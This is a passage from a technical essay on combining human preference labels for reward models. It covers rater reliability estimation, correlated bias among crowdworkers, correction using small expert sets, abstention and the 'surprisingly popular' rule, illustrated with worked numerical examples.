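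A separate experiment used MultiPref, which has 227 identified human raters. The adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a model from the Llama 3 family and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. This is the best evidence among these studies that the approach works on real disagreement about language-model answers. But weighting the raters may not have caused the gain, because the method had also helped when it treated everyone as one rater, and this experiment compared it only with plain DPO. The method gave most raters a reliability near 100% and a minority much lower values. Cao and colleagues did not check whether this minority was wrong more often, or whether it contained more crowdworkers than experts.

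The errors in MultiPref are real, and they may not be independent, because the crowdworkers share a liking for long answers. To check the reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and gave two simulated raters copies of the same dataset. They added noise to only one copy, and the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities as the noise increased. Because only one rater had added errors, this test could not show what happens when raters share errors.

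### The data these methods need

To weight raters, a developer needs to know who gave each label and to have enough labels from each rater. The median rater in PRISM gave 19 labels. With that many, 18% of random raters would get at least 12 right, so they would appear to be at least 63% accurate even to a developer who knew every right answer. Estimating reliability from agreement is harder still. Shejole and colleagues found that models with reliability parameters became somewhat less accurate when the data was sparse, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating the extra parameters.

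The raters' comparisons also have to overlap. *Crowd-PrefRL* requires every user to label every comparison, which would be far too expensive for a large dataset. The face data needs much less repetition because each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons, which connect the workers who judged it. In preference data for language models, most answers appear in only one comparison. If MultiPref's 227 raters divided its 10,461 comparisons evenly, with four labels on each, two raters would have only about 2.4 comparisons in common on average.

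A reward model can make raters comparable even when they never see the same answers, because all their labels train the same parameters. Hosseini and colleagues relied on this in their robot experiments, where each rater judged separate pairs. But their proof that the data determines the scores and reliabilities, apart from scale and sign, assumes that raters share comparisons. Without shared comparisons, a rater's apparent reliability depends on how well the reward model generalises from the other raters' topics to hers.

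### When agreement hides the informed raters

Suppose ten raters judge a large set of comparisons, and 40% of these contain a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer that is longer and friendlier than the right one. Eight raters always follow the cue and two never do. All ten are right on the other 60% of comparisons. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the cue is present. If raters are scored by how often they agree with the majority, the eight score 100% and the two informed raters score 60%, although the two are always right and the eight are right only 60% of the time.

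The trouble does not come from the eight raters' low accuracy. If they were still right 60% of the time but made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 89% of the time, and agreement with it would identify the informed raters correctly:

| Raters | Actually right | Agree with majority, independent errors | Agree with majority, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two informed | 100% | 89% | 60% |
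| Eight others | 60% | 64% | 100% |

Dismissing every rater below 70% would keep the right people in the first case, but in the second it would remove both informed raters and keep all eight who follow the cue.

The Dawid–Skene loop fails in the same way. It starts from the majority vote, gives the eight a reliability of 100% and the two a reliability of 60%, and recalculates the answers with these weights. The answers do not change, so the loop stops after one round. Even with reliability capped at 99%, the eight would have a combined weight of 36.8 against 0.8 for the two, so a wrong answer that won by eight votes to two would look practically certain. The spectral method gives each informed rater about a quarter of the weight it gives each of the others.

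More data would not help. The Dawid–Skene model assumes conditional independence, meaning that raters' errors are independent given the right answer, but in this example the eight always err together. If the eight are wrong on a comparison with the cue, the model treats this as eight separate mistakes, each with a probability of 40%, which would happen together only 0.07% of the time. If the two are wrong, there are only two such mistakes, which would happen together 16% of the time. The false explanation, that the two are wrong, is therefore far more probable under the model, and each additional comparison increases its advantage.

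Every rater in the example is right more often than not, so the example meets the usual requirement of a reliable majority. By the count that Hosseini and colleagues use, all ten raters are reliable and none are reversed. But a single reliability score cannot describe a rater who is always right on one kind of comparison and always wrong on another. Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust depend on context in future work, but agreement alone would still favour the eight raters on the comparisons with the cue. A difficulty parameter would not help either if it can only bring a rater's accuracy closer to one half, because eight raters being wrong would still be less probable than two being wrong.

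Some models include a term for the bias itself. FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues tested, allows a rater's choice to depend partly on features such as an answer's position on the screen. The developer has to specify these features in advance and know that they are irrelevant to quality. Position is clearly irrelevant, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more information.

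The developer can detect this problem from the labels. Take two of the eight and the two informed raters. Under conditional independence, multiplying the product of skills for one pair by the product for the other should give the same result however the four raters are paired. Raters in the same group always agree, so pairing them within groups gives 1 × 1 = 1. Raters from different groups agree 60% of the time, so pairing them across groups gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A discrepancy this large shows that there are two blocs of raters with shared errors or shared knowledge.

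Shapley and Grofman suggest treating each such bloc as a single voter, weighted by the bloc's reliability. This removes the eight raters' numerical advantage. The developer then has two voters who disagree on 40% of comparisons, and the labels are equally consistent with either being right.

Evidence from outside the votes can show which raters are more accurate. If gold comparisons showed that the two informed raters were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, the two would have a combined weight of 9.2 and the others 3.2. Starting from these values, the Dawid–Skene loop would side with the two on every comparison with the cue, and further iterations would not change that. *Users as Annotators* gets its outside evidence from how often each user prefers the answers of the model known to be stronger.

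## Finding informed raters when the majority is wrong

With ten gold comparisons, a developer can usually tell a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who guesses. If he accepts everyone who gets at least eight right, 93% of the 90% raters pass, along with 5.5% of the guessers. Less reliable raters are much harder to identify. To pass 90% of the raters with reliability p but only 5% of the guessers, the developer needs about

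n = ( (1.645 × 0.5 + 1.282 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

gold comparisons.

| Rater's reliability | Gold comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 60% | 210 |
| 55% | 850 |

The median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so a test of 210 gold comparisons would take about eleven times as long as the rating itself. Gold comparisons are practical for finding raters who know a topic well, but not for ranking raters who know a little.

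Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters contains 100 who are right 90% of the time and 900 who guess. If they all take a test of ten comparisons with a pass mark of eight, about 93 of the informed raters and 49 of the guessers will pass, so the share of informed raters rises from 0.1 to 0.65. A pass mark of nine raises the share to 0.88 but excludes about a quarter of the informed raters. An expert has to prepare only ten comparisons, since everyone can take the same test, and most of the cost is paying for the raters' 10,000 test labels.

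### Testing for the bias itself

A test can miss a shared bias entirely. In the earlier example, eight of the ten raters follow a misleading cue that appears in 40% of comparisons. On gold comparisons without the cue, all ten score 100%. If the developer draws ten gold comparisons at random, there is a 17% chance that at most two contain the cue, in which case all eight biased raters pass. If every gold comparison contains the cue, the two informed raters score 100% and the others score zero. The gold comparisons therefore have to cover the topics and features where the developer suspects a bias.

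Whoever scores the raters also has to score the comparisons where the longer answer is correct separately from those where the shorter one is. If the longer answer is correct in half the comparisons, a rater who always picks it gets half of them right, so her overall score looks like a guesser's. Her separate scores would be 100% and 0%.

A bias of 5 points is too small to detect in one person's answers, but the developer can pool the answers of a group. At the error rates in the table, he needs about 850 labels to distinguish such a group from guessers, such as ten from each of 85 raters. The labels should cover many comparisons, so that correlated errors on a few of them do not distort the result.

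All this helps only with biases someone has thought of. To find others, the developer can have experts label a random sample of the training comparisons, then check where their labels differ from the crowd's.

### A small expert set that corrects a large cheap one

The expert sample can also correct what the model learns from the crowd. Statisticians call the basic method prediction-powered inference. Suppose experts would prefer the longer answer in 48% of comparisons and cheap raters in 59%, and the two disagree on 15% of comparisons. The developer wants to estimate the experts' figure. He has 10,000 cheap labels and a few expert labels, all on comparisons that cheap raters have also judged. His estimate is

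expert average + d × (cheap average on the large set − cheap average on the experts' comparisons)

The difference in brackets shows whether the experts happened to receive an unusual sample. If cheap raters favour longer answers less often on the experts' comparisons than they do in general, the experts' average is probably too low. The cheap raters' bias cancels because it affects both averages in brackets equally.

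However, even unlimited cheap labels leave an error that depends on the number of expert labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, reduce this error by accepting some of the bias. Their estimate is

c × expert average + d × cheap average on the large set + (1 − c − d) × cheap average on the experts' comparisons

When c is 1, this is the fully corrected estimate. When c is smaller, a fraction 1 − c of the cheap labels' bias remains, but chance variation in the few expert labels matters less. If D is the bias, n is the number of expert labels, and S is the variance in those labels that the cheap ones do not predict, the best choice with abundant cheap labels is

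c = D² / (D² + S/n)

In the example, D is 0.11 and S is 0.12, so c is 0.67 with 20 expert labels and 0.95 with 200. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Estimate | 20 expert labels | 200 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Cheap labels alone | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full correction | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| Partial correction | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Partial correction helps most when expert labels are very scarce. In reward-model training, the averages are taken over gradients, the changes to the model's parameters computed from the labels. Nobody knows D in advance, and it changes as the model learns, so ABC-Align adjusts c and d throughout training.

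Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on about 78,000 comparisons, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and training only the layer that produces the score. They kept the original labels on a small fraction of the comparisons, which they treated as trusted, and flipped some of the others at random. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the rest flipped, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a fully corrected method and 64% for the trusted labels alone.

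Random flips are not a shared bias, so they also used smaller reward models as cheap raters. The disagreements between these models and the trusted labels mostly involved style, such as length and formatting. With 5% trusted labels, the accuracies were:

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
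| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction lowered accuracy once agreement fell to 66%, while Frankel and colleagues' method did best in every row. Its result in the last row is hard to explain, because an untrained scoring layer provides no useful information about which answer is better, yet adding its labels raised accuracy by five points over the trusted labels alone. Some of the gain may come from an effect on training that has little to do with correcting bias. In the first row, the cheap rater matched 82% of the trusted labels, while the model trained with its labels matched only 76%, so the developer would have done better using the cheap rater itself as the reward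 model.

When applied to DPO on UltraFeedback, the method reached 72% accuracy with 5% trusted labels. Training on trusted labels alone reached 64% with the same 5%, and 68% with 30%. The trusted labels came from GPT-4, so this experiment shows that a small set of labels can correct a noisier version of the same kind of labels, but not that it can correct labels from a crowd of people.

The correction fails if the expert labels are wrong, because the method treats every disagreement with them as an error by the cheap raters. It also fails if the experts see different kinds of comparisons from the cheap raters. Experts who label only everyday questions may find no bias, and the errors about drugs remain. Even a random sample of 200 comparisons contains only about two on a topic that makes up 1% of the data, so for rare, dangerous topics the developer needs to collect more expert labels and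 correct each topic separately.

Partial correction also leaves small biases in place. If D were 2 points instead of 11, the best c with 200 expert labels would be about 0.4, so 60% of the bias would remain. This choice of c minimises the estimate's error, but if the developer later optimises a policy strongly, a small consistent advantage can become a large one, so he might prefer a noisier estimate with less bias. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the remaining bias during training.

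### Modelling what raters can judge

A developer can build the raters' limits into the reward model instead of correcting the labels afterwards. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's choice is likely to match her true preference, given her knowledge and judgement. They report that, where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This change is in the right direction, but it does not by itself show that the models ranked answers more accurately.

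The mixture formula shows what such knowledge is worth. In the earlier example of drug interactions, where one label in twenty is informed and the rest are guesses, 52% of labels favour the better answer. A developer who knows the informed share can recover the informed raters' preference:

½ + (0.52 − ½) / 0.05 = 0.90

Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies any error by 20. With 1,700 labels, the observed 52% typically varies by 1.2 points, so the recovered 90% varies by about 24 points. A wrong assumption about the other raters can cause a larger error. If they share a 3-point bias toward the worse answer, the labels favour the better answer only 49.2% of the time. The same calculation then gives 33% instead of 90%, and the developer would conclude that informed raters mostly prefer the worse answer.

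The model therefore has to include the direction of the bias as well as the raters' lack of knowledge. Xu, Ye and colleagues add a probability that outside factors flip a rater's intended choice, and let it vary between comparisons. In principle, such a model can describe raters who are usually wrong about one topic and right about another. But suppose 40% of labels favour the warfarin warning. Raters might prefer the warning 90% of the time and have their choice flipped 62.5% of the time, or they might prefer it 40% of the time with no flips. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, so the developer needs gold comparisons or other outside knowledge to choose between them.

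*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what evaluators believe about the behaviour they judge. A rater who wrongly thinks ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may pick the reassuring answer because she wants the user to be safe. A developer who knows she believes this can treat her choice as evidence that she values safety, and train a model that combines this value with correct facts. But she might have picked the answer because it was kind, and a single choice does not distinguish the two motives. The paper analyses when this kind of ambiguity remains, and tentatively proposes using the internal representations of large pretrained models so that developers rely less on an exact account of people's beliefs.

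### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who already knows which raters are informed about a topic can send them the comparisons on it. Suppose pharmacists supply 1,000 of 10,000 labels, and 500 of the comparisons are about drugs. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, pharmacists label about 50 of those 500, so the informed share α is 0.1. If all 500 go to pharmacists, α is 1, and they can still label 500 comparisons on other topics. The total number of labels stays the same, but under the 1/α² rule each drug label is as informative as about a hundred assigned at random.

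Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested this idea with simulated robots and four simulated raters, each reliable in a different range of situations, so the reliability parameter β depended on both the rater and the pair of clips. Always asking the most reliable rater for each pair, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 259 to 890 for a walking robot and from 396 to 756 for a cart balancing a pole. The first improvement is clear, but the second is uncertain because scores varied widely and each average covers only five runs.

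Some pairs lay outside every rater's area of expertise. Choosing pairs of similar clips made such cases less common. It raised the walking robot's score to 950 but lowered the cart's to 580, perhaps because very similar clips give the model little to learn from. A mixed rule that also looked for pairs on which several reward models disagreed scored 939 for the robot and 794 for the cart. With language models, a question about the legal consequences of a prescribing error might also fall outside any one rater's expertise, because it might require both a lawyer and a pharmacist.

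The algorithm had access to each simulated rater's reliability, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. They suggest estimating expertise from how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions. This could identify raters who guess, but not raters with a consistent bias.

The most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) choose the rater whose answer should bring the learned scores closest to the true ones. A less reliable rater, with β = 1, makes more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so how often she makes them indicates the size of the difference. A rater with β = 10 is right 98% of the time even when the scores differ by only 0.4, so her choices reveal little more than which answer is better. Barnett and colleagues report that their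 rule works better than always asking the most reliable rater.

This result holds only if the developer knows each rater's β and mistakes become less common as the difference in quality grows. Neither condition is likely to hold for raters who follow a misleading cue. They may choose a dangerous answer as often as a slightly inferior one, and their frequent mistakes would then lead the model to score the dangerous answer nearly as high as the better one.

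Frankel and colleagues also mention recent systems that decide for each comparison whether to pay a person or use a language model's label. These systems must also predict who is likely to be right.

### Letting raters abstain

Raters may know better than the developer which comparisons they cannot judge. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) analyses an election in which voters all want the same outcome but differ in expertise. Each voter's opinion is right with a probability between one half and one. Voters know their own probability and can abstain without penalty.

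He finds that the least informed voters should abstain, even though they do slightly better than chance. A single vote matters only if the election is tied or one option leads by one vote. Because the others vote reasonably well, the better option is more likely to lead by one than to trail by one. A vote for the worse option is therefore more likely to change the result than a vote for the better one, so someone who is barely better than chance does more harm than good by voting.

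In a large electorate, people should vote if their reliability exceeds a threshold T that satisfies

average reliability of those who vote = T² / (T² + (1 − T)²)

If reliability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, T is about 71%, and 59% of people vote. Their average reliability is 85%, compared with 75% for the whole electorate. McMurray proves that when voters follow their best strategy, the group has the best chance of being right that an equal-weight vote allows. People of moderate expertise should take part even in a very large electorate. If a fifth of people were infallible and the rest had reliabilities spread evenly as before, half of the fallible people should still vote.

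Abstention works very well against random raters. If the eight uninformed raters of the warfarin question all abstain, the warning wins two votes to none. Abstention works much less well against a shared bias, because a misleading answer often makes people confident. If four of the eight admit they don't know and the other four confidently choose the reassurance, the warning loses two to four. McMurray notes that more people vote when they overestimate their own expertise, and in his model nobody's opinion is worse than a guess. Raters also need permission to abstain, and they lose money by admitting ignorance if a contractor pays only for completed choices.

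Many interfaces let raters mark a tie but not abstain. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) develops a way to train reward models on ties and on graded choices such as "slightly better". The method converts each grade to a probability, for example 60% for "slightly better" and 50% for a tie, and trains the model to predict it. In experiments with binary choices, three levels, five levels and exact probabilities, finer grades produced more accurate reward models on both familiar and new kinds of comparison. Including a certain proportion of ties also helped.

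Allowing ties removes the noise of forced guesses. Suppose one rater in ten is informed and right 90% of the time, and the other nine report a tie. About 40 labels are then enough to find the better answer with 95% confidence, compared with 420 if the nine choose at random. But the average label is still 0.54, so the learned score difference is still 0.16, instead of the 2.20 that the informed raters' labels alone would give. To avoid shrinking the difference, the developer has to leave out the raters who cannot judge. The interface should therefore offer "these answers are equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate options, so that the developer can keep the first in the training data and exclude the second.

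The method assumes only that raters' grades are unbiased, meaning that the average grade on a comparison equals the true probability that people prefer one answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* justifies this by the wisdom of the crowd, citing a classic experiment in which the average guess was accurate. This justification fails when raters share a bias. If everyone gives a dangerous answer a grade of 60%, finer grades reduce the noise in the labels and make the model more certain of the wrong preference.

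### Asking raters to predict each other

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can favour a minority without anyone knowing who belongs to it. Each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

A standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People give "yes" an average probability of 65%, but expect others to give it 75%. "No" gets 35%, more than the 25% they expected, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

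The rule works because people who know the answer often also know why others get it wrong. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can guess that many people will name Philadelphia, which is larger and more famous, while someone who believes the capital is Philadelphia has no reason to expect disagreement. The informed people therefore raise the predicted support for the wrong answer without adding to its actual support.

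Suppose six of the ten raters of the warfarin question choose the reassurance and expect 75% of people to agree. The pharmacist and the nurse choose the warning but expect 70% of people to choose the reassurance, because they know that patients often make this mistake. The other two guess the warning and expect an even split. The average prediction for the reassurance is 69%, but only 60% choose it, so the rule selects the warning, whereas an ordinary vote would have selected the reassurance.

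The rule can fail if the pharmacist and the nurse underestimate how common the mistake is. If they had expected only 20% of people to choose the reassurance, the average prediction would have been 59%, and the rule would have selected the reassurance by one point.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose eight raters give the right answer and two believe a false rumour that they know is unpopular. If all ten expect 90% of people to give the right answer, the rumour gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 10% and becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The method assumes that people who think they have inside knowledge usually do. This is more plausible for state capitals than for medical topics where false rumours are widespread.

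No published study appears to have tested the rule on preference data for reward models. Applying it would require an extra question for each comparison, and a difference of a few points on a single comparison would be meaningful only with many raters. With one label per comparison, the developer could still pool answers across a topic. If 49.5% of 1,000 choices favoured a drug warning but raters had predicted 45%, the difference would be nearly three times the typical chance variation in the choices. The developer could also train one model on the choices and another on the predictions, then look for answers that do better than predicted. A 2021 extension recovers full rankings of several options, for which the original method would need votes on every possible order. It is unclear whether raters can predict each other's choices between long answers well enough for any of this to work.

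### Who decides who is informed

All of these methods require the developer to judge whom or what to trust. The developer chooses the source of the gold answers, hires the experts whose labels correct the crowd, or assumes that people who expect disagreement know something the majority doesn't. If the experts share a bias, such as excessive caution or a preference for technical language, the reward model will learn that bias too.

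For factual questions, the developer can check the experts' answers by running a program, repeating a calculation, or comparing a diagnosis with a biopsy. For drug interactions, he can use records of what happened to patients who took both drugs. Experts with different training, such as pharmacists and emergency doctors, can also check each other because they are less likely to share a professional habit. If the developer suspects that the experts prefer technical language, he can include gold comparisons in which the plain answer is correct and the technical one is wrong.

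Another test is whether an explanation changes other raters' choices. If the pharmacist explains the bleeding risk and gives a source, lay raters who want safe advice should change their choice. The developer should also show some raters an equally polished argument for the wrong answer, because if that argument persuades them just as often, the test isn't evidence of expertise. These checks are imperfect, but raters who do well on several of them probably have knowledge that the crowd lacks.

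Outcomes cannot settle questions of value in this way. A patient's outcome cannot show how much honesty should count against comfort, and experts may agree only because they hold the same values. McMurray's argument for deferring to better-informed voters also depends on shared aims. In an extension of his model, each fact about the world leads a fraction ρ of people to prefer one policy and the rest to prefer the other, so two people want the same policy with probability ρ² + (1 − ρ)². This probability is 82% when ρ is 0.9, but only 50% when ρ is 0.5, in which case people can learn nothing about what they should want from someone else's well-informed vote.

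Many comparisons involve both facts and values. Suppose a user with advanced cancer asks about a treatment, and one answer states the survival rate while the other leaves it out unless the user asks for it. An oncologist can judge whether the figure is correct, but she cannot tell from her training whether this user would want to see it. If the developer gives her choice ten times the usual weight, he gives her ten times the influence on both questions. He can avoid this by asking her which answer is more accurate and asking people in the user's position which one they would rather receive.
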